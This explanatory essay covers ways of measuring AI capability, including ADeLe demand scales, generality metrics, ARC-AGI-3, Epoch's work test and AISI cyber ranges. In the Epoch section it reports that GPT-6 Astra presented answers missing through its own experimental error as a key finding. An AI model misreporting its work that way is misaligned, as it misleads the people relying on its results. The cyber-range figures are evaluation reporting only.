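The percentages come from the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1. The prediction is failure because the system's logic ability is two levels below the task's demand. Comparing totals would hide this shortfall, since the abilities add up to 9 and the demands to only 5. An evaluator can check the explanation by lowering the task's logical demand to 1 and keeping the other demands the same. If the system still fails, something other than logic is causing the failure.

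The prediction also depends on how we combine the four percentages. Multiplying them, as in the Animal-AI arena, gives a 7% chance of success. In the version of the paper published in *Nature*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026) tested a simple formula that averages the percentages instead. The variant they found easiest to justify, the geometric mean, gives 52% for these four numbers, which does not predict failure. With 18 demands, a single serious weakness would affect the average even less. Multiplication, however, can make the prediction too low, since a system with a 90% chance of meeting each of 18 demands would have only a 15% chance of completing the task.

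For their main predictions, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that combines many decision trees, instead of choosing a rule themselves. It learned from each model's past results which combinations of demands that model fails to meet.

### Agreement between raters

The ratings are useful only if different raters would give similar ones. Five authors rated 50 questions on each scale, with three raters per question. Their agreement averaged 0.83 on an index where 1 means identical ratings and 0 means no more agreement than random choice. It ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.7 good. The raters then discussed every question on which they differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority. GPT-4o's agreement with the final ratings averaged 0.86, with a low of 0.75 for applied science.

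These figures probably overstate the raters' agreement somewhat. The raters belonged to the team that created the scales, so they may have understood the rubrics better than outsiders would. The index also overstates agreement when most questions belong at the same level, as in spatial reasoning, where most rate zero. Even when raters do agree, they may share a mistaken idea of what makes a question hard for a machine, so a better check is whether the ratings predict which questions a machine will fail.

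### Predicting results on unfamiliar benchmarks

Zhou and colleagues scored their predictions with a statistic called AUROC. It is the probability that the predictor gave a higher chance of success to a random question a model answered correctly than to a random question the model got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

The table shows averages over the 15 models, with more weight on the more accurate ones. The second predictor is a language model trained on the text of the questions. The third, from the *Nature* version, uses only GPT-4o's rating of each question's difficulty on a scale of 1 to 5.

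| Questions to predict | Demand ratings | Trained language model | Single difficulty rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| From familiar tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.73 |
| From new tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| From new benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.70 |

The demand ratings hold up better on new material than the trained language model. Their predicted chances of success are also more realistic, with an average error of about 4 percentage points on new benchmarks, compared with 12 for the trained model.

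But the single difficulty rating does almost as well as the full set of scales on new benchmarks. The scales' advantage was large for GPT-4o (0.83 against 0.73) and small for the reasoning model o1-mini (0.73 against 0.71). Forecasters mostly care about models like o1-mini and its successors, so the average advantage overstates how much the scales would help them. The advantage may be small for o1-mini partly because there are too few hard questions, which leaves few failures to learn from.

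Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, reports "approximately 88% accuracy" in predicting how models like GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform, and says the method works on unfamiliar tasks. The figure probably comes from the AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87 for predictions about those two models on familiar tasks. On new benchmarks, the AUROCs were 0.83 and 0.82. An AUROC of 0.83 doesn't mean that 83% of predictions are right.

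The scales are more clearly useful for explaining results. One test in the set, based on a civil service exam, is meant to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also place considerable demands on most of the other abilities, so a low score could have many causes. A question's familiarity, length and guessability matter too. A predictor that used only measures of these (atypicality, volume and unguessability) reached 0.74 on familiar tasks, without any information about the abilities a question requires.

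The scales are also relevant to the debate over whether language models can reason. Microsoft notes that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another. Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) concludes that the two sides have been using tests with very different demands, and that AI can reason "but only to a point". The difference in demands explains why the scores differ so much, but it doesn't show whether a model that passes the easier tests is reasoning or using a shortcut, because the ratings describe the question, not how a model answers it.

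### Scores that don't depend on other models

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, a new model's results can change an old model's score. This can't happen with ADeLe, because the rubrics fix the demand levels and each ability score is calculated from only one model's answers. Llama's natural science score of 4.3 would be the same if none of the other 14 models existed. Adding questions at level 7 or 8 would hardly change the score either, since Llama's curve already predicts that the model would fail most of them.

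A developer could therefore write a threshold such as "level 5 in applied science" into a safety policy without worrying that other companies' models will change it. The policy would still have to specify the questions and the rater. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the curves depend on how demands occur together in the chosen benchmarks. A different rater could also shift the levels. DeepSeek-V3's average agreement with the human consensus was 0.83, about the same as GPT-4o's, but the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B's was only 0.74. These problems are easier to manage than a changing population of models, because a developer can keep using the same questions and the same rater for years.

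### The human element in the scales

The calculation still depends on people even when it leaves out other AI models. The levels of the knowledge scales correspond roughly to primary school, middle school, secondary school, an undergraduate degree and graduate study. Zhou and colleagues noticed that about a tenth as many people could answer questions at each level as at the level below, and used this as a rule of thumb for all the scales. By this rule, about one person in 100 can answer a level-3 question and one in 10,000 can answer a level-5 question.

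The researchers also express the rule in terms of groups. A question is at level 3 if 95% of random groups of 1,000 people would contain at least one person who answers it correctly. For that to happen, about three people in 1,000 must be able to answer it, so the two versions of the rule differ by a factor of about three. The difference matters little in practice because the researchers set the levels by judgment and did not test anyone.

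The volume scale is tied more directly to people because it is the logarithm of the time a fully competent person needs to read and complete the task. METR's formula also uses the logarithm of human time.

People also influenced the choice of scales. Zhou and colleagues started from categories in human psychology, animal research and AI. They wanted abilities that people would understand, so an ability we have no word for would not get a scale.

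For most of the scales, this human influence is much weaker than in a time horizon, which depends on how fast the timed workers were. If people turned out to be worse at logic than Zhou and colleagues assumed, no model's logic score would change, because GPT-4o rates each question against the rubric's description, not by how many people can answer it. The content of the tasks mainly determines the order of the levels. The spacing between levels, and the treatment of level 4 in logic as equal to level 4 in natural science, depend on the assumption about people. If that assumption is wrong, a model's profile can still show that its logic has improved, but not that its logic is better than its science.

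### Calibrating the scales to the world population

Some of the same researchers have since tried to make the human reference exact. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, define a question's level by the share of the world's population that could answer it:

level = −log_B(p)

Here p is that share, and the base B sets how much rarer success becomes with each level. With B = 10, a question that everyone can answer is at level 0, one that 10% can answer is at level 1, and one that 1% can answer is at level 2. The formula gives no level to a task that nobody can do. In base 10, a task that only one living person could do would be at about level 9.9, so higher levels require extrapolation.

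Romero and colleagues argue that some reference is unavoidable. An evaluator can measure short-term memory by how many numbers somebody remembers, and reasoning by the levels of a rubric, but the two results then can't be compared. They liken a shared reference to horsepower, which allowed people to express the power of a mill and a light bulb in the same unit. Using people as the reference and then measuring people with it isn't circular, just as we could define a unit of length as the average human foot and still use it to measure feet. They prefer people to AI models as the reference because the population of models changes so quickly. A human reference is also familiar, which helps policymakers understand what a number means.

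Researchers usually compare AI with a "human level" that is the average score of whoever was easy to recruit, often students or online workers. Romero and colleagues object to this and want to replace the average with the whole distribution, so that a level shows how rare an ability is.

The comparison with horsepower supports only part of this argument. An engine and a horse do the same physical work, but a skill's rarity among people is not obviously the same quantity as its difficulty for a machine. So a human reference can make scales comparable in human terms, which helps explain results to the public, but it can't guarantee that one level represents the same amount of progress for an AI system on every scale.

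To apply their formula, Romero and colleagues collected questions with known human success rates from five sources. These included PISA and TIMSS, two international school tests, and a reasoning test from UK Biobank, a large health study. They rated the questions on the ADeLe scales, then used language models to estimate what share of the world's population would answer each one correctly. If the tenfold rule were right, each additional demand level would divide that share by 10.

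| Scale | Fitted factor per level |
|---|---|
| Volume | 32 |
| Attention | 17 |
| Metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) | 6.7 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 |
| Quantitative and logical reasoning | 1.7 |
| Comprehension | 1.6 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 |

By these estimates, going up two levels makes success about 1,000 times rarer for volume but only 1.6 times rarer for spatial reasoning. For understanding other minds, the fitted line sloped the wrong way, probably because levels 3 and 4 had too few questions. If these figures are roughly right, comparing one ability with another on the original scales is misleading.

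The low factors may partly reflect the choice of questions. A school test contains few questions that nearly everyone gets wrong, because such questions would reveal little about most pupils. If questions at levels 1 to 4 all have success rates between 10% and 90%, the fitted factor can't be much above 2, however steep the true scale is. Testing the rule at level 5 would require questions that only a few people in 100,000 can answer, and a very large sample to find those people.

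### Language models as a substitute for a world survey

The estimates of worldwide success are the weakest part of the method. In one PISA question, pupils had to work out a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% of the 15-year-olds succeeded. The language model had to use the question and this figure to estimate what share of everyone alive in 2025 would succeed, and was supposed to allow for age, schooling, forgetting, health and language. "Everyone" includes babies and people with dementia, and Romero and colleagues point out that this makes "human level" easier for an AI system to reach.

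Nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population, so the researchers tested an easier kind of estimate. They gave the models the success rate of one group of test-takers, such as the younger ones, and asked them to estimate the rate among everyone who took the test. On a set of public reasoning tests called ICAR, the best model's estimates were off by 3 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for assuming that everyone did as well as the group.

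On TIMSS, the five language models mostly did no better than using one country's success rates unchanged as the estimate for all countries. The unchanged rates had an average error of about 13 points and a correlation of 0.83 with the true rates. The models had errors of 12 to 16 points and correlations of only 0.53 to 0.71, so even the best of them was worse than no adjustment at ordering the questions by difficulty.

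The correlation was about 0.59 for a group of mainly Western and English-speaking countries, including the United States, England and Australia, but about 0.02 for a group that included Singapore, Korea, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, where the estimates gave almost no indication of which questions were harder. Romero and colleagues see this pattern as a useful measure of cultural distance and expect better models to reduce the problem. But a scale calibrated to the world population needs to be most accurate where most people live, and most people live outside the countries where the estimates worked best. Giving a few hundred of the questions to representative samples in some of the countries where the models failed would show how far the fitted factors can be trusted.

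## Measuring generality without a human template

A profile of 18 abilities shows where a system is strong and weak, but not how general it is. Averaging the profile doesn't help, because a system that is fairly good at everything can have the same average as one that is excellent at half the tasks and very poor at the rest. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues, 2021) gives separate formulas for how much a system can do and how evenly it can do it.

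### Capability and spread

The calculation starts with a curve, ψ(h), which is the share of tasks of difficulty h that the system completes:

capability = ∫ ψ(h) dh

spread = √(2 × ∫ h × ψ(h) dh − capability²)

generality = 1 / spread

The integrals run upwards from a difficulty of zero. Capability is the area under the curve, so it has the same units as difficulty. The integral in the second line gives more weight to successes on harder tasks, so for a given capability, the spread is larger when a system passes hard tasks while failing easy ones.

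Suppose three systems take a test with equal numbers of tasks at each level from 1 to 10:

| | System C | System D | System E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks passed | all up to level 5, none above | half at every level | none up to level 5, all above |
| Capability | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| ∫ h × ψ(h) dh | 12.5 | 25 | 37.5 |
| Spread | 0 | 5 | 7.1 |
| Generality | infinite | 0.2 | 0.14 |

All three pass half the test. On a new level-3 task, System C will succeed, System E will fail, and System D has an even chance. Capability alone predicts the result only for System C. To compare tests with different scales, Hernández-Orallo's team also uses a normalised generality that runs from −1 to 1. System C scores 1, System D 0 and System E −1.

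The same arithmetic distinguishes the earlier Systems A and B, which had the same average score on tasks that take people 1, 10 and 100 minutes. If each tenfold step in human time counts as one level, both have a capability of 1.9, but System B's spread is 0.9 and System A's is 1.6. A system that passes 63% of tasks at every length would have a spread of 1.4, which is still smaller than System A's. However, we can't tell from the metric whether System A is uneven or human time is the wrong difficulty scale for it.

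The metric can also give a specialist and an unreliable generalist the same score. System D's spread would be 5 whether it mastered half the kinds of task and always failed the others, or had a 50% chance of success on every task. Repeated runs can separate the two, because a specialist's attempts at any one task will nearly all succeed or nearly all fail. The AI systems in METR's data lean towards this pattern.

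### Results for people, animals and machines

Hernández-Orallo and colleagues applied the metric to existing and new test results, including these:

| Test | Test-takers | Source of difficulty | Mean normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 496 people | features of the maze | 0.31 |
| Letter series | 48 people, 12 programs | Levin's measure | 0.41 |
| Distorted images | people, macaques, 6 neural networks | amount of distortion | 0.54 |
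| Remembering smells | 10 rats | number of smells | 0.28 |
| Primate Cognition Test Battery | people, chimpanzees, orangutans | results of a reference group | 0.91 |

On the letter series, two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet had high capability but were less general than most people. They solved some hard series built on such steps but failed simple series of other kinds. People were also the most general group at recognising distorted images. But in a set of simple computer environments, learning programs were about as capable as people and more general. All these machines are much older than today's language models, so the results are weak evidence about how general current AI is.

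The rats' low figure may reflect the test more than their ability. The number of smells hardly predicted whether a rat would succeed, although experimenters had assumed that a rat would perform well up to its memory limit and then fail. This suggests that the test was not measuring a fixed memory capacity.

A system's measured generality depends heavily on the difficulty scale. In a test of 419 programs that classify iris flowers, mean generality was 0.75 on one scale and 0.84 on another. A different program also ranked as most general, and the correlation between capability and generality went from −0.32 to 0.11. An evaluator could make any system look perfectly general by rating every task it passes as easy and every task it fails as hard, so the difficulties can't be based on the system's own results. If they come from the task itself, adding other systems to the data doesn't change any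 system's generality.

### General factors

Psychologists usually mean something else by general intelligence. In the early twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Factor analysis summarises such correlations by finding the single number per person, called *g*, that best accounts for the scores on all the tests. *g* accounts for about half of the variation in people's scores, according to *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)* (Flaim and Blaisdell, 2024).

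The strength of *g* describes how abilities vary across a group. If everyone in a group had identical abilities, there would be no variation for a factor to explain, however general each person was. In the maze study, no single factor explained more than about 12% of the variation, but some individuals were very general. With AI, an analyst could change the factor just by adding many copies of one specialised program to the data.

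Researchers have also reported general factors in other primates, mice, dogs and some birds. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* reports that such a factor typically accounts for about 40% of the variation. In *The evolution of general intelligence*, Burkart and colleagues (2017) found the evidence from rodents and primates consistent with general intelligence, but wanted more tests of whether the factor measures it.

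The leading factor can account for 40% of the variation in six tests even when the tests are only weakly correlated. If every pair of tests has a correlation of r, the factor's share is (1 + 5r)/6, which reaches 40% when r is just 0.28. Poirier and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, found an average of only about 0.19 across 555 correlations from animal studies.

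Small samples make the problem worse. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, notes that several of these studies tested fewer than 20 animals. If we gave six unrelated tests to 18 animals, the leading factor would typically account for about a third of the variation by chance. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* therefore treats the common factor it found in dogs as a statistical construct that needs outside evidence, such as a link to how much the dogs explore.

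The evidence for a general factor is stronger in language models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, compared 591 models on 12 tests and found a clear general factor, on which larger models tended to score higher. Epoch AI (2025), in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, examined the differences that remained after accounting for the general dimension. The main pattern was that some models, including Anthropic's Claude models, were relatively good at working as agents but weak at mathematics and vision, while others had the opposite profile. A single score therefore captures much of the difference between models but misses this consistent difference in their strengths.

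A general factor can appear without a general mental ability. Among schoolchildren aged 5 to 15, skill at spelling correlates with skill at throwing a ball because older children are better at both. Language models may likewise show a general factor because developers have increased computing power and training data together, which improved many separate skills at once.

For the same reason, finding a general factor in two groups doesn't show that they share it. The factor might reflect age among children and training budget among language models. *Intra-individual variation* raises this problem for animals, which may rely more on learned associations in tests that people solve by working out rules. Differences between groups may also follow a different pattern from differences within them. *A Modular Mind?* describes a study in which Schmitt and colleagues gave macaques and baboons the same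 tests and found that a general factor could not explain how the two species differed. To establish a shared factor, researchers would have to show that each test depends on it to the same degree in both groups, and that the factor predicts the same things outside the tests.

### The case for a human template

Some researchers deliberately use people as the template, and they have a strong argument that generality over all possible tasks is meaningless. Suppose the task is to predict the next digit in a row of 0s and 1s. For every sequence that continues with 0, there is another that starts the same way and continues with 1. Averaged over all of them, every method is right half the time, including blind guessing. One system can be more general than another only over some restricted set of tasks, so somebody has to choose the set. Even universal intelligence, a measure that covers every computable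 environment, gives more weight to environments that are simpler on a chosen reference machine.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how far it has to generalise. By this definition, if two chess players start with the same knowledge and become equally good, the one that needed 100 games is more intelligent than the one that needed a million. Chollet argues that a measure of intelligence is always tied to some range of tasks, and that we should therefore compare general AI with people and test it on problems that require prior knowledge similar to theirs.

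### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 applies this idea to 135 small computer games that come without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, describes the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The player sees a coloured grid and has to discover what each action does and how to win. The games require only basic knowledge, such as that objects persist and some things pursue goals, and contain no words or cultural symbols. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only games that at least two of them finished.

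The score for each completed level compares the AI with a typical successful person:

level score = (actions the person needed / actions the AI needed)²

If a person needs 10 actions, an AI that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. Later levels count more, and an AI gets limited credit for using fewer actions than the person. The human template thus determines what knowledge the games assume, which games are included and the unit of the score.

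At the launch in March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. A model would get about that score by finishing only the first of five levels in each game, with nearly four times as many actions as a person. By November, ARC Prize's official results showed 100% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

These scores depend on the software that connects the model to the game. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% in the standard setup, which keeps only the notes that the model chooses to carry forward, and 100% with an adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves. Claude Fable 5.2 led in the standard setup with 81.2%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar effect with an earlier model. People don't forget their reasoning after every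 move, so losing it looks like an auxiliary demand, and the higher scores are probably the better estimates of capability.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that this model, the predecessor of GPT-6.2 Astra, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. The benchmark therefore can't show much more progress by the best models. ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which will test whether AI can come up with new ideas. Each version in the series is designed to find things that people can do and AI can't. This is a good way to find remaining weaknesses, but it can't reveal abilities that people lack.

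### A human profile as the definition of AGI

Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use the human template more directly. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental skills are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They use humans as the standard because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. Their test has ten equally weighted parts, including mathematics, working memory, long-term memory storage and auditory processing. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

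The definition is unusually specific about whom it compares AI with, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, although it leaves open whether a system may rely on prompts from a person. The equal weights are harder to defend. A system that can't retain anything new between sessions loses only 10 points for this failure, and Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether such a system is really general.

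*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) penalises uneven scores. If a system scores 60% on nine of ten parts and 0% on the other, its ordinary average is 54%, but its geometric mean is zero. The measure combines many kinds of average, from lenient to strict, and gives GPT-5 a score of about 24%. How much a zero should matter depends on the purpose of the measurement. For example, a system that can't hear may be a poor receptionist but could still be good at hacking.

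A deeper problem is that the ten parts come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a model of human abilities based largely on which test scores go together in people. Skills may group differently in AI, as they do in some animals, so a high score on one part may be weaker evidence of related skills in a language model than in a person.

### Choosing the tasks by risk

The argument that generality over all tasks is empty shows that we have to choose a set of tasks, but not that they have to be human tasks. Someone forecasting danger can choose tasks by their bearing on risk. For cyberattacks, the set might include finding a software flaw, writing code that exploits it, moving through a network unnoticed and keeping access after the defenders respond. The measure would leave out auditory processing, and it might give a lot of weight to coordinating ten thousand copies of oneself, which no person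 can do.

Generality over this set would matter in practice because an attacker who needs all four skills can fail through weakness in one. A system that is moderately good at each may therefore be more dangerous than one that is excellent at three and very poor at the fourth. But if a human accomplice can supply the missing skill, the uneven system may be more dangerous.

People would still choose the tasks, and they may mostly imagine attacks that humans would carry out and miss other ways an AI system could be dangerous. Each danger would also need its own set of tasks, so a system's generality in cyberattacks could not be compared directly with its generality in biology. Testing a broad set of human abilities doesn't require anyone to guess the danger correctly, which is a reason to keep it as a supplement.

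### What "jagged" describes

Hendrycks and colleagues call the profile of current AI "jagged" because it combines great knowledge with serious gaps, particularly in long-term memory. The description is accurate, but it depends on using people as the standard, as Lewis's imaginary bat scientist illustrates. Suppose we scale three tests so that a typical adult scores 10 on each, and an AI system scores 1,000 for arithmetic, 10 for summarising articles and 1 for learning from a day's experience. If we rescale the tests so that the AI system scores 10 on each, the adult scores 0.1, 10 and 100, and the person now looks jagged even though neither one's abilities have changed.

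*ARC-AGI-3* also objects to the term because AI's strengths follow a pattern. It argues that reasoning models do well where they have enough knowledge of a field and where training can check their answers exactly. If so, forecasters could predict new strengths by looking for fields with plenty of data and automatic checking. METR's results fit this account, since models did worse on open-ended tasks than on tasks with checkable answers.

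The later success on ARC-AGI-3's own private games is harder to interpret. Developers may have trained their models on many similar games, as the foundation suspects they did for the earlier versions, or the models may have become better at learning unfamiliar tasks. The published scores are consistent with both explanations. Testing the same models on a new kind of game that developers had no reason to prepare for would be more informative.

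## Realistic tests and units of real-world effect

ARC-AGI-3's games and ADeLe's rated questions measure how a system does on problems that people wrote or collected for testing. Anyone worried about cyberattacks or unemployment wants to know what the system would do outside these tests. Evaluators can get closer to an answer by making the test resemble the situation that matters. They can also count what the system achieves, in units such as dollars or hours, instead of rating tasks by difficulty.

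### Sampling situations as well as people

In the 1940s the psychologist Egon Brunswik pointed out that his colleagues tested many people, because any one person might be unusual, but often put them all in the same artificial situation, which might be just as unusual. He proposed *representative design*, which samples situations too. In his study of how people judge size, an experimenter interrupted a student at irregular intervals during her normal days and asked her to estimate the size of whatever she was looking at. Her estimates followed the real sizes closely, even though a distant house can make a smaller image in the eye than a nearby cup.

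Earlier laboratory work had found that people judged size less accurately when they had fewer clues to distance. Alfred Holway and Edwin Boring (1941) asked people to judge the size of discs of light in a dark corridor. As the experimenters removed the usual clues, people's judgments drifted towards the size of the image in the eye. This is compatible with Brunswik's result, which describes how well somebody judges size in daily life, because it shows which clues make this possible.

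Brunswik used the term *ecological validity* more narrowly than most researchers do today. He meant how reliably a clue, such as image size, indicates the property a person is trying to judge.

His argument applies directly to AI systems, which are easy to test repeatedly in one situation. Suppose a system succeeds half the time on average, but its success rate varies between situations with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. A thousand runs in one situation would measure the success rate there almost exactly, but would typically miss the average over all situations by about 30 points. Ten runs in each of 25 situations would typically miss that average by about 7 points, with a quarter as many runs.

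### What chimpanzees know about seeing

Research on chimpanzees shows how much the choice of situation can matter. Daniel Povinelli and Timothy Eddy (1996) studied young chimpanzees that had learned to beg for food by reaching towards an experimenter. The chimpanzees then faced two experimenters, only one of whom could see them. For example, one wore a blindfold over her eyes and the other wore one over her mouth, or one had a bucket over her head and the other held a bucket beside hers. In most pairings, the chimpanzees initially begged from either person about equally. They did choose correctly when one experimenter had her back turned, but they could have done so by following the rule "beg from whoever is facing you". Povinelli and Eddy found little evidence that chimpanzees understand what it means for somebody to see.

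Brian Hare, Josep Call and colleagues (2000) tested the same ability with a contest over food. A subordinate chimpanzee and a dominant one waited on opposite sides of a room containing two pieces of food. The subordinate could see both, but a barrier hid one of them from the dominant. Subordinates went for the hidden piece more often, but showed no such preference when the barrier was transparent. In some tests the experimenters gave them a short head start, so they had to choose before seeing which way the dominant went.

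Hare and his colleagues thought that competition brought out the ability because it resembles chimpanzee life. Chimpanzees compete for food constantly, but they rarely meet someone who has food and waits to be asked for it.

Povinelli objected that the subordinates might only be responding to behaviour. After years of losing food to stronger animals, a chimpanzee could have learned that a dominant goes for food it has been facing and leaves food it hasn't. A chimpanzee following this rule would make the same choices without any idea of what the other animal sees. The objection is a particular problem for realistic tests, because animals have had more chances to learn rules for situations they meet often. The result also depended on the set-up. Povinelli and a colleague failed to repeat it, but Hare's collaborators later succeeded and attributed the difference to the layout of the room.

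Realistic tests usually give the experimenter less control, as fieldwork does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of crows that drop nuts on roads and eat the ones that crack. Daniel Cristol and colleagues (1997) found that the crows didn't drop more nuts when a car was coming, though someone who only watched them might think they were cleverly using traffic to crack the nuts.

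Sometimes experimenters can have both. Katja Karg and colleagues (2015) let chimpanzees discover that they could see through one screen but not through another. In the test, both screens looked opaque from the chimpanzee's position, and a human competitor sat where only one of them blocked the competitor's view. The chimpanzees tended to take the food that the competitor couldn't see. They probably drew on their own experience of the screens, because a rule about faces and posture would not have helped. When the researchers instead measured whether the chimpanzees followed the person's gaze, they did not use that experience. Competition again brought out an ability that did not show in a less natural test.

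Povinelli's problem is severe for language models, because everyday tasks are the most likely to appear in their training data. An evaluator can follow Karg's example by starting with a realistic task and changing a detail so that a memorised solution fails.

### A test on one organisation's own work

Epoch AI tests models on its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. A model has to gather context and use tools as an employee would (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Its score is the share of the requirements for an employee's work that its output meets, and 100% means that Epoch could hand the task to the model.

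In the October 2026 round of the work test, six models attempted 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65% each, and both were also near the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

Hong (2026) tested the next versions in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly level on the index in November, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on Epoch's tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models met the standard for employees on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the main findings.

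Some of these failures would be hard to detect with a conventional benchmark. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. A question with an answer key would not expose this mistake, because someone else would already have designed the experiment. The models generally did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on tasks that call for judgment, as in METR's tests.

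The 17-point gap is still weak evidence about work in general. It comes from one small organisation with its own taste in charts and research questions. If the November round also had about 11 equally weighted tasks, each was worth about 9 points, so large differences on two or three tasks could account for the whole gap. Epoch also changes the set of tasks as models improve. It dropped a simple charting task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, so the model's average leaves out that success.

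A score of 65% also doesn't mean that a model is two-thirds of the way to replacing an employee. Hong and her colleagues note that models may be meeting the easier requirements, and that Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of this work if a person had submitted it. Lewis observes that the relation between score and usefulness varies by activity. An autopilot that gives the right control inputs 99% of the time may be as useless as one that does so 90% of the time, because its usefulness depends on the last fraction of a percent. In scientific discovery, by contrast, even occasional success could be transformative.

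### Which work to sample

GDPx, another test of realistic work, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, produced a different ranking. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, November 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, despite its poor results in software engineering. The firm wrote the benchmark's 206 tasks, which cover 11 fields, with 14 specialist partners.

The two tests sample different work. Kan and colleagues chose fields in which they expect the most advanced models to have the greatest impact, such as chip design, trading and cybersecurity, and deliberately left out others, such as government and real estate. They criticise benchmarks whose fields are chosen by their share of the economy, arguing that many ordinary tasks can't justify the price of a top model. An economist predicting the effect on total employment would have good reason to choose fields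 by their share of the economy instead.

Brunswik's method requires a population of situations to sample from. For a student judging sizes, that population was the situations in her daily life. "Work" has no such obvious boundary, so two realistic tests can rank the same models differently. A buyer should prefer the test whose tasks are closer to the job they need done.

### Counting effects instead of rating difficulty

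Epoch's test keeps a human anchor, since the pass mark is what the organisation expects of an employee. An evaluator can avoid this by reporting what the system did and what it cost. Each of the usual units can change even when the system stays the same:

| Unit | What else can change it |
|---|---|
| Stages completed | how the designer divides the task into stages |
| Cost per success | the price of computing |
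| Time taken | the speed and number of the chips |
| Money obtained | market prices, and how much money was there to take |

Cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for practising attacks and defence, are a good source of such figures. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built one called The Last Ones, where a complete attack takes 32 steps. The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 completed nearly all the steps, while GLM-5.2, whose weights anyone can download, got about as far as the older Claude Opus 4.5.

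The number of steps a system completes has a true zero, but it can be a poor guide to the harm an attacker could do. Suppose each step depends on the one before, and a system has the same chance of success at every step. With a 90% chance, it gets through about 9 of the 32 steps on average and finishes the attack 3% of the time. With a 98% chance, it averages 23 steps and finishes 52% of the time. Complete attacks become about 15 times as common, even though the average number of steps rises less than threefold.

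Cost per success combines price and reliability:

cost per success = average cost of an attempt / success rate

If an attempt costs $100 and succeeds one time in five, each success costs $500 on average, assuming the attacker can keep trying. In a defended network, a failed attempt may alert somebody who locks the attacker out, which makes a cheap but unreliable system much less useful. AISI said its earlier ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alert, so cost per success in them is probably lower than in a well-defended company.

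According to the same article from The Decoder, a test run of 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. The most expensive run cost about 70 times as much as the cheapest. If a company halves its prices, its model's cost per success halves too. This changes what an attacker can afford, even though the model has not become more capable.

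The time a model takes is also adjustable. Lewis points out that a provider can roughly halve a model's response time by using more computing power, which has little to do with how clever the model is. But it matters a great deal to a defender whether an attack takes an hour or a month.

### Twelve runs against one network

AISI's hardest range so far, Zero Energy, simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. Unlike The Last Ones, it has strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI needed five months to design, build and secure the range, and that AISI's chief executive had expected it to hold for much longer.

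| | GPT-6.2 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 12 of 12 | all 11 that finished | none |
| Median time to succeed | 15.4 hours | 42.6 hours | – |
| Median cost of a success | $168 | $429 | – |

Both Astra models had a 100% success rate, but they differed in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed a little over a third of the time and about two-fifths of the money that the other needed. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Cost and time can therefore still measure progress after a pass rate reaches its maximum, as long as prices and hardware are comparable.

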